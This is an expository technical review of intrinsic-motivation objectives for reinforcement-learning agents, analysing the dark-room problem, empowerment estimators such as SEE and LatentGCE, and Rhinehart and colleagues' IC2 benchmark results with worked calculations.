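Both sides of the dark-room debate agree that a surprise minimiser with the right expectations would leave the room, but they disagree about whether those expectations are part of the principle of surprise minimisation. Van de Cruys and colleagues think an organism's body and niche supply its initial expectations, and everything else follows from minimising long-term prediction error. Sun and Firestone think the expectations are ordinary desires, which defenders have added because surprise minimisation doesn't explain behaviour without them.

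For an animal, this is partly a dispute about how to describe preferences that evolution has already provided. A robot has no evolutionary history, so someone has to provide its preferences. In the calculation with expected free energy, the agent stopped the particle only if its preferences made a resting particle more than four times as probable as a loose one, and the formula for G does not set that ratio.

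## Why empowered agents can neglect their surroundings

An agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to leave the dark room, because it can do very little there, but it might still neglect what it finds outside. It might estimate empowerment badly, or its designer might have measured empowerment over the wrong variables. The definition of empowerment might also be at fault, because it rewards having options, whatever the agent then does with them. Better algorithms can improve the estimates, and a designer can choose other variables, but a fault in the definition would affect even a perfect agent.

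### Bad estimates

Ji and colleagues compared SEE, their skill-based method, with the older estimators VIM and LatentGCE on simulated robots. A four-legged robot in a closed arena has the most room to move in the middle, but with either of the older methods it barely moved from where it started. When Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the position of a ball, the robot again stayed mostly still with VIM. With LatentGCE it sometimes reached the ball, but then kicked it into a corner of the arena. Two walls limit where the ball can go from there, so the robot's empowerment should be low.

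A robot that does this has low true empowerment, so it isn't exploiting the objective, and a more accurate estimate would steer it away from the corner. VIM's estimates were very large at the start of training and unstable afterwards.

A weakness of the comparison is that Ji and colleagues had to implement both older methods themselves. VIM has no public code, and the public code for LatentGCE leaves out the version they needed. They checked their implementations on two small problems, a pendulum and a ball in a box. LatentGCE correctly gave the highest empowerment to the upright pendulum and to the centre of the box, while VIM did neither, as the inventors of LatentGCE had also found.

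Estimates can also go wrong if the agent practises its skills in the wrong places. In SEE, each skill starts wherever the potential policy has taken the agent, so the agent learns what it can do there. When Ji and colleagues trained both policies from the usual starting position, the robot learned good skills for that position, but its potential policy no longer reliably reached the middle of the arena. A robot gripper also no longer reliably reached its blocks.

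Better estimates of empowerment don't always lead to richer behaviour. In the survival game Craftax-Classic, SEE rewards skills with a classifier's raw score minus a correction. The correction makes the score a lower bound on information but discourages exploration. SEE normally leaves it out at first and phases it in during training. Agents that had the correction throughout unlocked far fewer achievements. Agents that never had it unlocked more than nine per episode, compared with 7 to 8 for standard SEE, although their scores no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. At least some of the useful behaviour therefore depends on how the agents explore during training.

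### Which effects count

Empowerment measures only the effects that show up in a chosen variable at a chosen time. If an agent opens a valve that floods a cellar but never observes the cellar within its horizon, the flood adds nothing to its empowerment.

Belikov gives an example in which an agent's effect is missed only because the horizon is too short. The agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. It observes 0 until it has made both choices, and then observes 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. The first choice doesn't change the next observation. If the first choice was equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing the second choice alone doesn't help predict the result. The one-step information therefore adds up to zero, but the two choices together give 1 bit of information about the final observation.

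Effects that don't matter can also add a lot to an agent's empowerment. Suppose a panel has 16 buttons, and each one shows a different picture on a screen. Each picture reveals which button the agent pressed, so pressing the buttons equally often gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The agent's empowerment is therefore at least 4 bits, even if the pictures have no connection with anything else in the environment. Measuring empowerment over the true state instead of the agent's observations wouldn't remove the problem, because the picture on the screen is part of that state.

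A designer can exclude the panel by measuring empowerment over something else. The 2026 paper *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* defines empowerment with a "sensor", a matrix that selects which parts of the state the agent should try to control.

In most of their experiments, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment over only part of what the agent observed: the ball's two coordinates, nine coordinates for three blocks, or 12 numbers describing the inventory in Craftax-Classic. The policies could still use everything the agent observed, but the classifier that scored the skills received only these variables. In Craftax-Classic, they left out health, hunger and thirst. Ji and colleagues explain that full control over these would include skills for making the agent less healthy.

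The four-legged robot walked to the middle of the arena when its score counted all 42 variables, including the ball's position. It went to the ball only when the score counted nothing but the ball's position. An agent can therefore ignore an object that is included in its score if it can get more information out of something else.

### Unlimited information from tiny movements

The problem is worse for continuous variables such as positions and joint angles. In the one-dimensional case described earlier, an action can carry ½ log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power) bits. As the noise approaches zero, this amount grows without limit, however small the movement.

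For example, suppose a robot can twitch a leg by about 1 millimetre, with a random error of about a thousandth of a millimetre. If these are standard deviations, the signal has a million times the power of the noise, so the twitch can carry about 10 bits. Walking might move the robot by about 5 metres, with an error of 10 centimetres because its feet slip. That carries only about 5.6 bits, so a robot that maximises empowerment would do better to stand still and twitch its leg.

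Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove that this can happen in its most extreme form. They imagine an agent with K skills, each of which takes it straight to its own final state. They then look at the agent's state at a random later time. With probability 1 − γ it is still at the start, which reveals nothing, and otherwise its position identifies the skill. The agent's empowerment is therefore

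γ log₂ K

With γ = 0.95, 16 skills give 3.8 bits and a million skills give 18.9 bits. A continuous space has room for any number of final states, so empowerment has no upper limit.

Those final states can also all lie inside a ball of any radius ε. If the reward for a task changes by at most L per unit of distance, the average rewards from any two skills differ by at most 2γLε. For a million skills whose final states lie within a millimetre of one point, and a reward that changes by at most 1 per metre, the difference is at most 0.0019. The agent has 18.9 bits of empowerment, but its choice of skill has almost no effect on the reward.

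The usual remedy is to limit how finely the agent can distinguish results. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, do this by dividing observations into steps of size ε or by assuming some sensor noise. A position along a one-metre track, measured to the nearest centimetre, has about 100 possible readings, so it can carry at most about 6.6 bits. Takahashi and Hayashi add that real bodies always have thermal and sensor noise, so the infinite case is an idealisation.

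In the leg example, adding sensor noise of 5 centimetres cuts the value of a twitch from 10 bits to about 0.0003, while walking still provides about 5.5 bits. But the designer has to choose a resolution that suits the task, as Jung and colleagues did by trial and error. Five centimetres would suit a robot crossing a room, but would make empowerment useless for threading a needle.

Ji and colleagues added noise of this kind when they trained SEE's classifier on the robots, but not in Craftax-Classic, where they measured empowerment over the inventory. The noise helped but wasn't enough by itself. In one variant, they trained the classifier only on skills that began from a recorded starting state, which is closer to the definition of empowerment than SEE's usual method for robots. When they measured empowerment over all 42 variables, this variant reached high information values without meaningful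 behaviour, and the potential policy hardly moved the robot. It did learn to approach the ball and the blocks when they measured empowerment over those alone.

One possible reason is that small effects on many variables add up. SEE's noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. If a robot could vary each of 42 variables independently by 0.02, each would carry only about 0.11 bits, but together they would carry 4.5 bits, slightly more than the panel of buttons. Ji and colleagues say instead that the classifier overfitted to small disturbances. If so, some of the information may have been an error in the estimate, but their results don't show how much.

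Part of SEE's success comes from a restriction on what its classifier can detect. The classifier identifies a skill from the difference between its learned descriptions of two states, which favours skills that keep moving in one direction. Ji and colleagues replaced it with a more flexible classifier that could use any feature of the two states. In the ball task, the ball then reached only 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for SEE, and the final skills barely moved the ball. When all 42 variables counted, the flexible classifier gave higher estimates of empowerment than SEE's, although the robot explored less.

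### Having options without using them

We can test the definition itself with the two-room example, which avoids the other two problems. The agent knows the rules, so it can calculate its empowerment exactly, and there are no tiny movements to exploit. The table gives our own calculations of one-step empowerment, measured separately over the agent's next observation, the true state and the particle alone.

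| Situation | Next observation | True state | Particle alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dark room, particle loose | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Beside the loose particle | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Beside the particle after stopping it | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the dark room, the agent can stay and see a blank, or change room and see the particle. The stop action doesn't work there, so it has the same result as staying. The agent can't choose which cell it sees the particle in, but any view of the particle differs from a blank. The agent can therefore produce two distinguishable results, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment.

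When the agent is beside the loose particle, it can stay and see the particle still loose, change rooms and see a blank, or stop the particle and see it at rest. These three results never overlap, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Once the agent has stopped the particle, staying and stopping have the same result, so its empowerment falls to 1 bit.

An empowerment maximiser therefore goes to the busy room, stands beside the particle and never stops it, which is the watching policy in the earlier table. The position is valuable partly because the agent can stop the particle from there, and doing so would end that ability.

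Computing empowerment over the true state instead of observations gives the same values. The particle's random jumps make the next state less predictable, but they don't make the results of the agent's actions harder to tell apart. Empowerment subtracts the randomness that remains once the action is known, so disorder lowers empowerment only if it interferes with the agent's control. Switching from observations to states therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself.

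Measuring empowerment over the particle alone, which is equivalent to making only the ball count in SEE, doesn't help either. The agent has even less reason to be in the dark room, but stopping the particle still reduces its empowerment, this time from 1 bit to zero. So even though the designer has specified what matters, the agent keeps its control over the particle without using it.

Looking further ahead doesn't change the result. With a two-step horizon, an agent beside the loose particle has about 1.80 bits of empowerment over its observations and 2.16 bits over the true state. After it stops the particle, it can see only either the particle at rest or a blank, so its empowerment is 1 bit at any horizon.

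If the agent could release the particle again after stopping it, it would have three distinguishable results available whether the particle was loose or at rest. It would then have no reason to avoid stopping the particle, but no reason to stop it either.

An empowered agent would stop the particle if doing so gave it enough new options. Suppose stopping the particle unlocked two doors to new rooms. The agent could then choose to see the particle at rest, a blank or either of the new rooms, and these four options would give it 2 bits of empowerment. Ji and colleagues ran a similar test in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. Their agent started at the bottom of a hallway, picked up a key at the top that gave it access to more of the grid, and then went to the middle of the room. Agents like this change their environment to gain options.

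### Stuck with one object

If we put the panel of buttons in the dark room, an agent with a one-step horizon goes back there. Beside the panel, it can see any of 16 pictures, a blank or the particle after one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 18 ≈ 4.17 bits, compared with 1.58 bits beside the particle. The agent therefore stays by the panel, and it doesn't need to press any of the buttons to keep this empowerment.

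Belikov compares agents that get stuck with a controllable object to people who become addicted to computer games. Both the object and the game have many states and respond immediately and predictably. He also describes a robot that might learn to fill its notebook with random symbols. Ten letters chosen at random from a 26-letter alphabet would carry 47 bits.

Belikov rewards agents for effective empowerment, which measures the information that their actual choices carry, so his agents would have to press the buttons. They too can spend all their time at the panel.

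Belikov thinks changing the agent probably can't solve this problem, and suggests changing the environment instead, by making every action use energy. When energy runs low, the agent's movements become unreliable or some of its actions stop working, which reduces its empowerment. The agent would then have to leave the panel to recharge, but it could return afterwards and would still have no reason to attend to the particle. Belikov hasn't yet tested this proposal experimentally.

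### What defenders can reply

Defenders of empowerment can say that some of these cases rest on a misunderstanding of what it is for. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* introduces it as a measure of an agent's influence on "the world it can perceive", and *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) interprets it as the number of futures an agent can select and tell apart through imperfect sensors. On this view, leaving out effects that the agent never observes is not a failure, because they are outside the definition.

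Takahashi and Hayashi treat empowerment as a property of the connection between a body and its environment, not of any particular policy. They use observations by default and recommend that researchers say so if they use the true state instead.

This is a fair defence of empowerment as a measurement. A high score for the agent beside the particle is correct, because the agent has three options there. Problems arise when a designer uses the measurement as an objective and expects the agent to look after its surroundings. Because empowerment is relative to a body and its sensors, the designer must also decide what those sensors should cover, as Ji and colleagues did with the ball and the inventory.

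A second reply is that an agent should also use the options it gathers. In SEE, the potential policy accumulates empowerment and the skills then use it, so an agent that stood beside the particle forever would be running only the potential policy.

We can add this second stage to the two-room example. When the agent is beside the loose particle, the distribution that conveys the most information gives equal probability to staying, leaving and stopping the particle. If each is a skill and the agent draws one at random, it stops the particle one time in three. This is better than never stopping it, but the other two skills are just as good by the agent's own standard. Similarly, SEE's skills kick the ball in many directions, and none is right until someone specifies where the ball should go.

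Defenders can accept this, since they often present empowerment as preparation for tasks that nobody has set yet. *The Geometry of Empowerment* gives some support to this idea. Suppose there is a finite number of states, and each has a random reward drawn independently from a normal distribution that favours no state over another. Once the agent learns the rewards, it picks its best skill. Ji and colleagues prove that its expected reward is then at least

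I ÷ (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

where I is the information its skills carry, measured with natural logarithms. This works out at roughly half of I, so an agent with informative skills is guaranteed some benefit when a task arrives.

However, more empowerment doesn't always mean more benefit. Suppose that from one place an agent can reach either of two states with certainty, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. From another place it can aim at any of three states, but it reaches its target only 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, which gives it only 0.66 bits. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the agent can expect about 0.56 from its best choice in the first place and 0.59 in the second. An empowerment maximiser would choose the first place, although the second prepares it slightly better.

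The guarantee also depends on treating every state alike. Ji and colleagues prove that if the tasks people care about concern only a few parts of the environment, an agent can have as much empowerment as we like and still gain almost nothing from it. In the panel example, the 4 bits from the buttons would be useless if every task depended only on whether the particle was at rest. Ji and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between what an agent can control and what is rewarding, and conclude that empowerment alone can't correct it.

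## What three visual-control benchmarks showed

The two-room calculations assumed an agent that knew the rules of its environment and updated its beliefs exactly. In 2021, Rhinehart and colleagues made a similar comparison with agents that had to learn from images. They tested SMiRL, empowerment and five rewards computed from beliefs, without giving any agent a task reward.

### The environments

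Rhinehart and colleagues wanted environments that hide some information from the agent, contain moving objects it can affect, and provide images as observations. Most standard benchmarks hide very little, so the team built two environments and took a third from VizDoom.

TwoRoom is a grid seen from above, with an empty dark room on the left and a busy room on the right. Particles start at random positions in the busy room and bounce off its walls. The agent can move in four directions, do nothing, or tag a particle, which stops it permanently. To control the environment, the agent must find the particles and stop them. The small version has 5 × 5 cells and two particles, and the agent sees the 3 × 3 cells around it. The large version has 15 × 15 cells and five particles, and the agent sees 5 × 5 cells, or about a ninth of the area. Episodes in both versions last 100 steps.

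In OneRoomCapture3D, the agent shares a large room with a bouncing box and sees through a forward-facing camera. It can turn 20 degrees left or right, move forwards or backwards, and lock the box in place when close enough. It can also stand next to the box and trap it against a wall. Rhinehart and colleagues count the box as captured in both cases, and measure how much of the 150-step episode the box spends captured.

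In DefendTheCenter, the agent stands in a circular arena while monsters approach. It can only turn left, turn right or shoot, and its camera shows only part of the arena. Episodes last 500 steps. To control its environment, the agent must find the monsters and shoot them.

For each environment, Rhinehart and colleagues also measured how often the agent had the moving objects in view. In TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D, they used the objects' true positions to calculate visitation entropy, which is low if the objects stay put.

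### The agents they compared

Four of the five belief-based rewards were described earlier: certainty, state information gain, niche creation and IC2. The fifth adds niche creation to information gain. All five agents used the same kind of latent state-space model and exploration policy, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward.

Rhinehart and colleagues point out two natural ways to extend SMiRL to environments the agent can only partly observe. Their SMiRL baseline treats the observation as if it were the state, while niche creation uses the agent's belief as an estimate of the state.

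The empowerment agent's reward was an estimate of its empowerment, which LatentGCE computed from an image. Zhao and colleagues had introduced LatentGCE in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020).

The comparison also included a random policy, which chose every action with equal probability, and an oracle, which had information the other agents lacked. In TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D, the oracle was a script that went to the nearest moving object and froze it. In DefendTheCenter, it was a neural network trained on the game's own reward.

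Rhinehart and colleagues evaluated the agents after 5 million environment steps. They trained each method with three seeds and ran 50 episodes per seed, so each average below covers 150 episodes.

| Reward or policy | Small TwoRoom: particles stopped | Large TwoRoom: particles stopped | OneRoomCapture3D: time box captured | DefendTheCenter: monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
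| Niche creation + information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| Random | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

The next table shows how much the agents saw. The percentages are the average share of particles in view or the share of time the box was in view. The last column is the average number of monsters in view.

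| Reward or policy | Small TwoRoom | Large TwoRoom | OneRoomCapture3D | DefendTheCenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 66% | 46% | 67% | 0.94 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 94% | 50% | 88% | 1.16 |
| Niche creation | 46% | 0% | 1% | 0.75 |
| Certainty | 1% | 0% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Information gain | 55% | 23% | 54% | 1.15 |
| SMiRL | 27% | 9% | 20% | 0.89 |
| Empowerment | 46% | 0% | 22% | 0.86 |
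| Random | 28% | 14% | 16% | 0.90 |
| Oracle | 91% | 46% | 96% | 0.80 |

The random policy is a strong baseline in some of these environments. In the small TwoRoom it stopped 61% of the particles, because an agent acting at random in such a small space soon tags some. An agent that stopped far fewer had learned to do something other than tag particles.

### Agents that hid

Rhinehart and colleagues report that SMiRL agents tended to hide from the moving objects, often in TwoRoom's dark room, and cite the agents' low control and visibility scores as evidence. The control scores support this claim, since SMiRL did worse than the random policy in all four tests. The visibility scores are weaker evidence, because SMiRL agents had the objects in view about as often as the random policy did, except in the large TwoRoom, where they saw 9% of the particles and the random policy saw 14%.

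A mixture of behaviours could explain this. In the two-room calculation, hiding from the particle and stopping it gave equally predictable observations, so a surprise minimiser had no reason to prefer either. If SMiRL agents hid in three quarters of the episodes in the small TwoRoom and stopped the particles in the rest, they would get roughly the scores in the tables, though other mixtures would fit too.

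The DefendTheCenter result contrasts with earlier VizDoom experiments, in which SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. In one of those earlier tasks, TakeCover, the agent could only step left or right, so it couldn't turn its camera away from the enemies. In DefendTheCenter, turning is most of what the agent can do. The earlier agents also needed help to learn. *SMiRL* reports that they ended VizDoom episodes as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting view, until the researchers made them invulnerable during training.

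### Agents that watched

Agents with the information-gain reward usually looked for moving objects and left them alone. In the small TwoRoom, they had 55% of the particles in view, twice as many as the random policy, and stopped none. In DefendTheCenter, they turned until a monster was close, then swung the camera back and forth with the monster in the middle. They killed one monster in every five episodes.

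Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a sequence from DefendTheLine, another VizDoom task. The information-gain signal was high when a monster appeared nearby and low when a monster disappeared after being shot, because the model could predict the disappearance. Shooting a monster therefore removes a source of reward. For the same reason, the watching policy was the best one for this objective in the two-room calculation.

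The calculation predicts that an empowerment maximiser will stand beside the particle and never stop it. The empowerment agent in the small TwoRoom also behaved much like this, with 46% of the particles in view and none stopped. In OneRoomCapture3D, the agent saw the box slightly more often than the random policy did but captured it slightly less often.

The calculation doesn't explain the other two results. In the large TwoRoom, the empowerment agent neither saw nor stopped any particles, although by definition an agent has more empowerment when a particle is within reach. In DefendTheCenter, it killed 16.2 monsters per episode, slightly more than the random policy. LatentGCE's estimates may have been poor in these environments, so the calculation may match the small TwoRoom result partly by luck.

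### Agents that took control

IC2 was the only reward that beat the random policy at controlling objects in all four tests. It closed about 92% of the gap between the random policy and the oracle in the small TwoRoom, 50% in the large one and 46% in OneRoomCapture3D. In DefendTheCenter, it killed as many monsters as the oracle and closed 90% of the gap in the game's own score. Rhinehart and colleagues say that their method approached expert-level performance in several environments, which is fair for the small TwoRoom and DefendTheCenter.

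IC2's effect on the particles' visitation entropy was more mixed. In the small TwoRoom, this entropy was 0.22 for IC2, 1.19 for the random policy and 0.13 for the oracle. In the large version, the figures were 3.13, 3.40 and 1.02, so IC2 closed only about 11% of the gap between the random policy and the oracle, although it stopped more than half the particles. Timing may be part of the reason, because the entropy covers the whole episode and a particle that the agent reaches late has already visited many cells. But the entropy doesn't depend only on how many particles are stopped, since agents that stopped none scored 3.32, which is better than the random policy.

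Agents trained on the combined reward, niche creation plus information gain, did slightly better than those trained on IC2 at stopping particles in the large TwoRoom and at capturing the box. They also kept the objects in view more often in every test, as we would expect from a reward for informative observations.

The IC2 agent usually captured the box by approaching and locking it, while the agent with the combined reward usually trapped it against a wall without locking it, so that the box bounced between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the second agent left the box some room to move because the movement kept supplying information.

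This difference shows up in the entropy of the box's position, which was −0.96 for IC2 and −0.06 for the combined reward. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative; a position spread evenly over half a unit of length has an entropy of −1 bit.) The random policy scored 0.12, so the combined-reward agent hardly improved on chance by this measure, even though it captured the box 84% of the time. Some of its training runs also went badly, which raised its average entropy.

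In DefendTheCenter, agents trained on the combined reward killed no monsters, and their average game score was 1,964, below the random policy's 2,114. They watched monsters as the information-gain agents did, and Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the information-gain part of the reward had overwhelmed the other part. In their summary, they nevertheless say that both IC2 and the combined reward achieved a high degree of control in each environment. For the combined reward, their figures support this only in TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D.

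### Whether inferring the state was enough

The comparison between SMiRL and niche creation is the closest these experiments come to testing the main idea. If the only problem were that the reward is based on observations, niche creation should have done clearly better than SMiRL.

The empowerment agent stopped 50% of the particles in the small TwoRoom, compared with 25% for SMiRL, and killed a few more monsters than SMiRL did. But it captured the box less often than SMiRL and stopped no particles in the large TwoRoom. It did worse than the random policy in all four columns of the first table, although its DefendTheCenter score of 2,182 was slightly above the random policy's.

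The niche creation agents also found ways to avoid looking. In the large TwoRoom they saw no particles, and in OneRoomCapture3D they had the box in view 1% of the time. In DefendTheCenter, they tended to shoot the monsters visible at the start and then alternate between turning left and turning right. The game has no action for doing nothing, so this kept them facing the part of the arena they had just cleared.

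The mismatch with the theory was even clearer for the certainty reward. In the two-room calculation, hiding was the worst policy for certainty, yet certainty agents in the small TwoRoom had only 1% of the particles in view and stopped only 6%. The published results don't show whether the learned model was too confident about particles it couldn't see or the policy hadn't learned to collect the reward.

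IC2 adds its bonus for uncertainty to niche creation, and the combined reward adds information gain. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute the success of these rewards to the additions. They think IC2's bonus kept the agent in DefendTheCenter looking for monsters that could surprise it. The best results therefore came from a reward that departs from the simple argument for minimising the entropy of the averaged belief.

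Rhinehart and colleagues also plotted the rewards over the first 20 steps of selected episodes in OneRoomCapture3D. When an agent locked the box, every reward except information gain was high. When it moved in to trap the box against a wall, the IC2 and niche creation rewards fell during the approach and rose once the box was in place. Trapping the box therefore increases an agent's total reward only if the episode is long enough to make up for the lower rewards during the approach, as with the walk to the shelter in the earlier weather example. In these episodes at least, niche creation rewarded the right behaviour, so its agents must have had some other difficulty, such as failing to find that behaviour during training.

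### How much weight the results can bear

Three seeds are a small sample. Running one trained policy 50 times shows how that policy behaves, but gives little evidence of what another training run would produce. If one run stopped every particle and the other two stopped none, the average would be 33%. The standard error would be about 4 percentage points if we treated the 150 episodes as independent, but 33 percentage points if we treated each training run as one result. Rhinehart and colleagues report standard errors but don't specify in the main text which kind they are.

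Even so, one lucky run can't explain the difference between IC2 and empowerment in the small TwoRoom. IC2 averaged 95% over three runs, so each run must have stopped more than 80% of the particles. Empowerment averaged 0%, so none of its runs can have stopped more than a few. One lucky run could explain IC2's 58% in the large TwoRoom, and most of the smaller differences in the tables.

The environments also favoured control. Rhinehart and colleagues required environments with moving objects that the agent could affect, and in TwoRoom a single action stops a particle for good. That requirement is reasonable for a first test, since an agent can't demonstrate control where none is possible. But we can't tell from the results what IC2 would do about objects the agent can't stop, such as the traffic in Freeway.

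The measures of success also suit IC2, because they reward stability and IC2 is meant to stabilise the state of the environment. The empowerment agent's score of 0% shows that empowerment isn't a substitute for an objective that stabilises the environment, but it doesn't show that the agent had little empowerment.

The benchmarks also tested empowerment with only one estimator, LatentGCE. Zhao and colleagues had shown that it could be used to balance an inverted pendulum from images, but in that task the object that mattered was always visible. Later experiments with LatentGCE on simulated robots, described in the previous section, give another reason to doubt its estimates.

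#### Did the baselines have the same advantages?

IC2's control policy receives the agent's current belief, which contains a memory of earlier images. Rhinehart and colleagues don't specify what the SMiRL and empowerment policies received. In the original VizDoom experiments, SMiRL's policy received the last four images and the averages and variances from its density model. Four images wouldn't help an agent remember a monster it turned away from 20 steps ago. If the baselines had even less memory, searching for objects and returning to them would have been harder.

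IC2 also had an exploration policy, which the baselines lacked. Every control policy explored in the same way during its own training, but IC2's also relied on a model trained with the exploration policy's data. Rhinehart and colleagues' settings allow 10 million steps in total, split equally between IC2's two policies. The 5 million steps at evaluation are therefore probably the control policy's alone, which would mean the model had learned from 10 million.

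Agents that minimise surprise can need an extra incentive to explore. In HauntedHouse, the original SMiRL agents didn't explore enough to reach the safe room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places.

Neither advantage fully explains the results. The certainty, information-gain and niche creation agents had the same memory and exploration policy as IC2, and they mostly failed to control anything. Lack of exploration also probably doesn't explain SMiRL's result in the small TwoRoom. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and a random agent there stops most of the particles, so SMiRL agents must have stopped particles early in training. They had little reason to keep stopping them, because hiding from the particles was just as predictable.

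Another reason to trust the SMiRL baseline is that four of SMiRL's seven developers, including Berseth, co-wrote the IC2 paper. They knew the method well and had no obvious interest in making it look bad.

### Later tests

No independent replication of this comparison appears to have been published by October 2026. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) presented *Intrinsic Control of Variational Beliefs in Dynamic Partially-Observed Visual Environments* at a machine-learning workshop, but it comes from the same team and project.

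The best separate evidence that surprise minimisers hide comes from Fickinger and colleagues, although their SMiRL agents avoided flashing lights that they couldn't catch and stop. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022), a survey with no new experiments, warns that an agent of this kind would prefer to stay somewhere predictable when it sees only part of its environment.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) comes closer to the second half of the comparison. It tests agents that, like IC2, learn a latent state-space model and compute their rewards from the states it infers. The rewards are novelty, information gain and empowerment, and the agents train in four environments without a task reward. Agents that combined information gain with empowerment generally did at least as well as agents with either reward alone. This fits the finding that a two-part reward can succeed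 where each part alone fails, although the parts here are different.

The same experiments showed a problem with novelty rewards based on learned states. A few dimensions of the model's representation kept changing as it learned, so familiar situations continued to look new and the agents collected reward without exploring anything.

Researchers have also continued to propose new objectives. *Controllable Information Production* (Shah and Tiomkin, 2026) reports that its objective is effective on standard benchmarks for intrinsic motivation. Tiomkin also co-invented LatentGCE. A more direct test of what empowered agents ignore would be to run a newer estimator such as SEE in TwoRoom, OneRoomCapture3D and DefendTheCenter, which nobody appears to have done. If agents using SEE also watched the particles without stopping them, it would be harder to blame LatentGCE for the failure.

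## Can an objective over an inferred state fail too?

Rhinehart and colleagues want an agent to minimise the entropy of its averaged belief, and in the two-room example it can do this only by stopping the particle. But the IC2 reward, which gave the most consistent control in their experiments, is a different measure, and an agent can maximise it by staying equally uncertain at every step.

### The gap between IC2's aim and its reward

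The entropy of the averaged belief, q̄, is the average entropy of the agent's beliefs plus their average divergence from q̄, and the aim is to make this total small. The IC2 reward is the negative of the divergence alone, so it penalises an agent for changing its beliefs but not for being uncertain. A divergence is never negative, so the highest possible reward is zero. An agent gets this reward whenever its current belief equals its average belief, even if both are spread evenly over every possibility.

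The table gives the long-run rewards in the two-room example, in bits per step. These are our own calculations.

| Reward | Hide | Watch | Intervene | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Hide or intervene |
| Niche creation | −2 | −2 | 0 | Intervene |
| Niche creation + information gain | −2 | 0 | 0 | Watch or intervene |

The hiding agent's belief always gives each cell a probability of 1/4, so its average belief does too. The divergence between the two is zero, so its IC2 reward is zero. Niche creation is the expected logarithm of the average belief, which here is log₂(1/4) = −2, and the agent gains no information to offset this.

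The watching agent is certain of a different cell at each step, while its average belief is spread over all four. Its IC2 and niche creation rewards are therefore both −2. It also gains 2 bits of information per step, which brings the combined reward to zero. The intervening agent's belief and average belief both settle on one cell, so all its rewards approach zero.

Only niche creation rewards stopping the particle above all other behaviour, because its average over a long episode is −H(q̄), the quantity the agent is meant to maximise. Yet Rhinehart and colleagues got the best control by adding a bonus to niche creation, as in IC2 and the combined reward.

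Over an episode of fixed length, IC2 can favour hiding in the dark room over stopping the particle. If the agent starts in the dark room and stays there for a 100-step episode, its belief never changes and its total reward is zero. If it instead goes to the busy room and stops the particle, it loses 1 bit on arrival. At each later step t, it has spent t − 2 of its t steps in the final state, so its reward is log₂((t − 2) ÷ t). Its total reward is about −13.3 bits. If the agent starts in the busy room, hiding and stopping the particle both total about −6.6 bits.

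The combined reward has a different problem if the particle moves slowly. The information-gain formula compares the agent's current belief with predictions that each assume a definite previous state, and averages the results. Suppose the particle stays in its cell with probability 0.97 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.01. A hiding agent's evenly spread belief is then far from every prediction, because each one puts nearly all its probability on one cell. The hiding agent scores 2.99 bits per step although it has learned nothing, while a watching agent scores 0.24. The combined reward becomes about 1 for hiding, −1.8 for watching and 0 for intervening. The trained agents didn't hide in TwoRoom, so either this effect was weak there or the code calculated information gain differently.

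### Why trained agents stopped the particles anyway

IC2 agents stopped nearly all the particles in the small TwoRoom, although by our calculation they had no reason to prefer this to hiding. Several explanations are possible, but all are conjecture.

Real particles don't jump to a random cell at every step. Suppose the particle stays in its cell with probability 0.7 and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. An agent that sees the particle and then hides becomes less certain of where it is over several steps, and each change in the agent's belief lowers its reward. If the agent starts in the busy room, hiding now gives a total reward of about −7.5 bits over 100 steps, while stopping the particle still gives −6.6.

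This advantage exists only if the agent has seen the particle and so could lose track of it. In the small TwoRoom, the agent probably sees a particle early on. In the large version, it sees less of the area, and IC2 agents stopped a smaller share of the particles. This result fits the explanation, but five particles are also harder to catch in a larger space.

IC2's approximate beliefs may also have made hiding less attractive. IC2 builds each belief from five samples of the latent state. If these were five random guesses at the particle's cell, the belief would fluctuate around the even distribution, and a hiding agent would lose about 0.54 bits per step. Each sample instead contributes a whole distribution, so the true penalty was probably smaller, but it would still have favoured having a stationary particle in view over hiding.

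Finally, training may not have found the best policy for the reward. IC2 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. Even random actions stop most of the particles in the small TwoRoom, so the agent experienced stopped particles from the start of training. Once it was stopping nearly all of them, it had little to gain by trying the dark room instead.

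In Rhinehart and colleagues' plots of the rewards, every reward except certainty was fairly low when an agent in OneRoomCapture3D looked at the box without capturing it. This confirms that IC2 favours capturing over watching. But none of the plotted episodes shows an agent turning away from the box, so the plots can't settle whether IC2 can fail this way. A direct test would put a trained agent in the dark room and compare its reward for staying with its reward for leaving to stop the particles.

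### Things the model leaves out

An agent can't be uncertain about something its model doesn't represent, and Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent could choose not to move at all.

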